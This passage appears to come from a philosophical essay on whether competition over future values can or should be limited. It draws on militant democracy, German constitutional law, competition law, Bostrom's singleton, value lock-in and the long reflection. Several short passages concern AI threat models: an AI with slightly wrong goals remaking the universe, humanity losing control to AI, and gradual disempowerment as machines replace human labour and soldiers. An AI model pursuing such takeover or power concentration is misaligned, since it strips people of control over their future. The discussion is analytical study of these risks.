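Before Popper wrote his book, Loewenstein (1937), a German constitutional lawyer in exile in America, had proposed stopping would-be tyrants before they could win. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, he described fascism as a universal movement that already covered more of the world than constitutional government did. He called for a "militant democracy" that would ban antidemocratic parties and their private armies, restrict freedom of speech and assembly where necessary, and set up a political police.

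*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* gives Finland as one example of a new republic under threat from both left and right. In 1930 the far-right Lapua movement pressed the Finnish parliament to pass laws against communists. Two years later its supporters took up arms, and the government used one of those laws to ban the movement. The result was fortunate, but it shows that people who demand such a law can't be sure whom it will be used against.

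West Germany put the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 21(2) makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the existence of the state. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can make that finding. It banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it found the aims of another far-right party, the NPD, unconstitutional, but refused to ban it because its chances of achieving them were negligible.

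Two-thirds of both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, but Article 79(3) bars any majority from removing certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The article doesn't list itself as protected, so a parliament might try to repeal it first and the principles afterward. Most German lawyers think this would also be invalid. A determined majority could do it anyway, but it would have to break the law openly, which might warn others in time to resist.

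Someone who values elections for their own sake can support both articles. They can reject a winner who would abolish elections without any further standard for good results, because that winner would destroy what they value. This is an exception to the dilemma's fourth premise, that such a person has to accept whatever wins. But the exception is narrow, and does not cover a party that promised to persecute a religious minority and hold a fair election every four years. Excluding that party requires a reason besides the survival of elections, such as the German constitution's protection of human dignity.

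### The abuse of limits

Suppose that each election has a chance *h* of bringing in a government that ends elections for good. The chance that elections survive *n* rounds is then

$$(1-h)^n$$

If *h* is 2 per cent, elections have about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rounds. If a power to ban parties cut *h* to 0.5 per cent, that chance would rise to about 61 per cent. But a government could also use the power to shut out its rivals. If the chance of this were more than about 1.5 per cent per round, the power would make elections less likely to survive.

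The worry has historical grounds. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by Udi Greenberg, who argues that the idea influenced the American government during the Second World War. As a preventive measure, the government held Japanese Americans and thousands of citizens of Latin American countries in camps. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, objects more generally that Loewenstein's approach is a kind of conservatism that can itself damage democracy. A law against enemies of the existing order may easily also apply to people who want to improve it.

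A narrower test would lower this risk. China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025) quotes the academics James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, who complain that people have used Popper's paradox of tolerance to stifle free speech. On their reading, Popper wanted people to be open to all sorts of ideas and to refuse tolerance only to those who shut down debate by force. Judges can also check violence more easily than aims. But a test of violence would not exclude a would-be tyrant who used no violence before winning office.

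Even a broad test may miss the most common danger. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn of a "slow process of death by a thousand cuts" that older techniques may no longer stop. A government might replace a few judges one year and redraw some districts the next, even though no court would ban its party.

### Winning a market

Competition law mostly lets companies keep the market share they win. Under both American and European law, a bakery that sells nine-tenths of a town's bread because people like it has done nothing illegal. But it may break the law if it uses its position to make the only flour mill refuse to supply other bakers. Authorities can also block a merger that would harm competition too much.

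Courts have good reason to be lenient with successful firms, because firms compete partly in the hope of winning. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He ruled against Alcoa anyway, partly because it had kept adding capacity before newcomers could meet the growing demand. It is often hard to tell whether a firm is outcompeting its rivals or preventing them from competing.

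This approach depends on a state that is stronger than any firm and will still exist after one of them has won. There would be no such authority over the winner of a contest among civilisations.

### Only a singleton

Bostrom argues that people may have to create a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. He reasons that if uncontrolled evolution would eliminate conscious, eudaemonic agents, only a singleton could prevent this.

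Bostrom considers two ways to intervene. The first is to prevent dangerous competitors from arising. Digital minds could check every copy for errors, but minds also change by learning, gaining new abilities and combining with one another. Preventing all of that might take a ban on experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical way to make those people disappear.

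The second way is to change which traits succeed. Bostrom rejects the complaint that his proposal would help the weak and unfit, because laws and customs already help decide which traits succeed. Banning the most competitive ways of working would lose a lot of output, so he would rather tax them and subsidise the eudaemonic. In the earlier example, the music-loving type A grows by 3 per cent a generation and type B by 5. If the two are equally common and resources do as much for A's growth as for B's, a tax that slows B to 4 per cent could pay for a subsidy that raises A to 4 per cent, which would stop A's share from falling.

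The A's could instead try to protect themselves with their own money. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The B's may become powerful enough to rob them or to get laws passed in their favour. Some of the A's children may turn into B's. And even if a million people want music to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

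A single country couldn't solve the problem by taxing its own B's. Suppose a country with the tax grows by 4 per cent a generation, while an equally large country with only B's grows by 5 per cent. The country with the tax would have about 28 per cent of their combined population after a hundred generations, and about 9 per cent after 240. Selection would now be acting on countries instead of families. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might abandon its policy long before anyone overran it. A singleton could keep the tax because it has no rivals to outgrow it.

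Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could leave most of life unregulated. It wouldn't need to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, since some might be useful, such as unconscious robots that increased total wealth. It could give colonists of other stars a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

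Whether the argument extends from one country to the whole world depends on how a falling share affects the country. The policy is doomed if the neighbour can use its larger population to invade. But if the country can defend its borders with few resources, it can keep its tax and its music for as long as it likes, even as its share shrinks. Bostrom would still regret what the neighbour did with the rest of the universe, but that loss is separate from the country losing its own policy.

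### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi thinks any one of three conditions could, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Without any of them, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future, which almost nobody would have chosen. Markets and elections could continue under any of these conditions. Assadi counts a competition as part of a chosen future if somebody deliberately set it up for a purpose.

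A world government might form gradually as national leaders handed over power, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent could give it nearly all of the world's output. Political units have tended to grow larger over history, but none has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, since one that fell apart after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

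People can sometimes coordinate without an outside authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey risked overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. The fishers enforced the system themselves by watching each other.

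Powers that might go to war face harder problems than the fishers did. Suppose two countries agree that the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, so they divide some disputed land 60 to 40 without fighting. The first country is now stronger and may demand more land, and the second cannot make it keep its promise. Each country could deposit a large sum with a third party as security, or the two could jointly build machines that enforce the treaty automatically, but they would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon it still had.

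If defence had a strong advantage over attack, people would not need an agreement. The sea once gave foragers on remote islands this advantage. But people would first have to hold on to territory until defence became easy, which might mean giving up a great deal. Assadi doubts they would be willing to wait.

He combines the three conditions in a formula. Let *E* be an evolutionary future, *W* a world government, *C* strong coordination and *D* a strong defensive advantage. Then

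$$P(E) \geq P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

The bars mean "given that". Someone who puts the three probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent should think an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent likely, provided that people don't go extinct or lose control to AI first. Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future. He may overstate this a little, because three probabilities of 20 per cent bring the lower bound below 1 per cent. But the true probability could be much higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

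### Tyranny, rot and suppressed newcomers

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global totalitarian state is the worst possibility for human freedom. Its rulers would have no outside world to compare themselves with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even protect it, because a nervous regime can avoid all change more easily than it can work out which changes are dangerous.

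Hanson expects a world government to decay. In his blog post *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he says that the complex structures people use to overrule competition consistently rot over time. Old software, for example, can collect so many patches that nobody dares to change it. A firm with bad software loses customers to a newer firm, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson also expects such a government to prevent people from settling other stars, because distant colonies would threaten its control. Civilisation would then be stuck in one place, and its government's decay would eventually cause it to decline too.

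Caplan's worry is a partial reply to Hanson's. Most of the rotten institutions we know about had rivals waiting to replace them, so we can learn little from their history about how long one could last without rivals. A world government might govern worse and worse and still survive for a very long time, which would be bad in a different way from the collapse Hanson predicts. Hanson's claim about colonies is also uncertain if Bostrom's obedient colonists are possible, though nobody has tested whether obedience can last for millions of years. One of Hanson's readers replied that nuclear weapons have made competition between nations too dangerous, because one country could blackmail the rest of the world.

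Carlsmith favours some limits on competition, but the power to impose them frightens him. Whoever held that power would need great foresight and would have to deal with competition at every level, from individuals to whole institutions. People tend to imagine their favourite version of central control but get a different one. He notes that guilds and monopolies get worse at their work while they keep everyone else out. He also compares someone with this power to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

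The comparison fits because newcomers can't argue for themselves before they exist. Foragers deciding whether to ban farming could have foreseen some of the malnutrition it would cause, but not that it would eventually lead to anaesthetics. A controller has the same problem whenever something new appears, because it can see what the newcomer threatens more easily than what the newcomer may lead to.

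### Locking values in

A controller might also try to make its values permanent, which people who study the long-term future call lock-in. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, reports an argument by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues that very advanced AI could make this possible. Until now, values have changed partly because rulers die, armies rebel and rival states win wars. Machines that never aged, kept an exact record of a government's goals and staffed its army could remove all three causes. A dictatorship might use them this way, but a democracy could also decide to lock something in after a long public debate.

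Vallinder is wary even of the democratic version, because people have often depended on knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone. In 1860, European explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior. Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant and made their own bread, but they grew weaker and some starved. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without an elaborate preparation, which local people had developed by trial and error over many generations. If institutions and moral ideas improve in a similar way, any generation that makes them permanent will probably preserve mistakes that later generations would have corrected.

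Rivalry can also protect the people who point out mistakes. Vallinder cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that Europe's division into many states helped bring about the industrial revolution. A thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another country and keep publishing. But this division also led to centuries of war, so the example supports having somewhere to flee to more than it supports every kind of rivalry.

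It is also unclear whether cultural competition selects good values as well as it selects good recipes. In an experiment Vallinder describes, ten generations of five volunteers learned a difficult task. Those who could learn from all five members of the previous generation did much better than those who could learn from only one. But the experimenters had decided in advance what counted as doing well. Outside the laboratory, a custom may spread because it improves people's lives, or because it leads them to have more children or win more wars.

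Vallinder takes account of this by proposing to lock in only what prevents worse kinds of lock-in and guides people towards arrangements that nobody could have designed. He draws on the philosopher William MacAskill, who argued in 2022 for a morally exploratory world with free speech, fairly free migration and rules that stop any one country from dominating the rest. Article 79(3) does something similar for one country by making a few things permanent so that everything else can keep changing. Vallinder worries that even a democratic world government might leave too little room for competition. MacAskill had noticed how similar countries' responses to COVID-19 were. For example, none of them allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the vaccines developed in early 2020.

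Limiting competition also raises the question of who is entitled to decide. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith considers Lewis's fear that one generation will gain the power to choose the values of all later ones. Lewis compared such people to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith points out that even a fully democratic decision wouldn't remove the problem. If a thousand generations as large as ours followed, a unanimous vote today would represent only about one person in a thousand. But if we refuse to decide and competition shapes their values instead, later generations still don't get to choose.

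### A balance of power

Good values may be able to survive without winning. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, begins with the common worry that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would remake the universe into something worthless. The same reasoning seems to apply to other people, since nobody's values exactly match anyone else's. Someone who fully accepted this reasoning would trust only themselves with the future, and only until something like reading a book or falling in love changed their values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that one agent has complete power. People with different values can usually live together because none of them has complete power.

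He doesn't think dividing power is enough, because machines that cared only about staples could divide it among themselves. So agents with good values need enough strength to protect themselves, though they don't need to rule. How much strength that takes depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the others are likely to combine against them.

One reader thought this kind of argument could also count against ordinary population growth, which adds people who don't share your values and reduces your share of power. Yet few people would be better off if the world had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, since more people also means more trade and more inventions. The reader admitted that the new arrivals would be a danger if they were warlike or formed a natural alliance against the rest. Most of us live very well with a tiny share of the world's power, but we can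 do so only while the powerful have some reason to leave us alone.

That reason may not last. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they need people to take part. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and soldiers can't ignore them altogether. If machines did the work, generated the tax revenue and fought the wars, people could gradually lose their influence without anyone attacking them. A balance of power on paper, such as a vote for everyone, might then protect them much less than it does now.

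### Banning only a few competitors

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing every value system except the locust-like ones, which aim only at growth and consumption. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values had to be kept from becoming too powerful. He still wanted to check other ways good values might lose, such as because those who hold them are reluctant to lie or steal. The suggestion is roughly the approach of Article 21(2), which leaves most parties free to compete and excludes the few that would end the competition.

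Banning locusts in space is harder than banning a party in Germany, for two reasons. First, the ban has to work before the locusts leave, because nobody can catch them if they set off first at close to the speed of light. The German court could wait in the NPD case because a weak party isn't much of a danger until it grows. Second, it's hard to decide who counts as a locust. If competition gradually makes ordinary colonists more like locusts, there may be no obvious point at which others should ban them.

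It might be better to restrict what competitors do, as competition law does. An inspector could check whether a colony had stripped a star system or launched more ships than the rules allowed without knowing the colonists' motives. Carlsmith mentions limits on settling space, reproduction and military power as possible remedies, but he finds them scary because they give somebody a great deal of control. Limits on conduct also restrain harmless colonists as well as dangerous ones, but the harmless ones can see what the rules require and don't have to persuade a suspicious authority that their motives are good.

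### Reflection as another process

People could also try to settle the future by thinking about it. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both defended a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works out what to aim for before doing anything irreversible. This would replace competition with deliberation, at least for the largest questions. But deliberation is also a selection process, in which arguments compete for people's agreement and may win it because they are true, eloquent or flattering.

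Carlsmith doubts that careful people would all end up with the same values. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco, where several lines share the same track through the city and then separate towards distant towns. Moral theories likewise agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they disagree about extreme cases. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might fill the universe with blissful minds, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty one. People can learn from events that their predictions were false, but nothing corrects their values in the same way unless there are moral facts that they can detect.

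The four attitudes to the poetry prize apply here as well. Someone might trust reflection as the bookseller trusts the judges, because it usually leads to good answers, and still reject a monstrous conclusion. Someone who defined the good as whatever people would endorse on reflection would be closer to the prize's secretary, and would have no such reason to reject it. Carlsmith's doubts are a problem for both views, because if two equally careful groups reach opposite conclusions, reflection is weaker evidence of what is good, and defining the good by reflection gives two conflicting answers.

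In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse see some hope in bargaining, rather than relying on most people to agree about what is best and act on it. Groups with different values can trade away what each cares about least. For instance, the utilitarians could each take some of the galaxies. But threats could spoil such bargains, and so could a concentration of power that left most groups with nothing to offer.

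A long reflection would need protection from anyone who preferred to race ahead, so it could not begin without a world government, a reliable agreement or a strong defence. It would also have to end, and if the participants could then vote to bind everyone who came after them, they might choose badly and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They would need a rule like Article 79(3) to keep the question open, and some reason to expect the winners to obey it.
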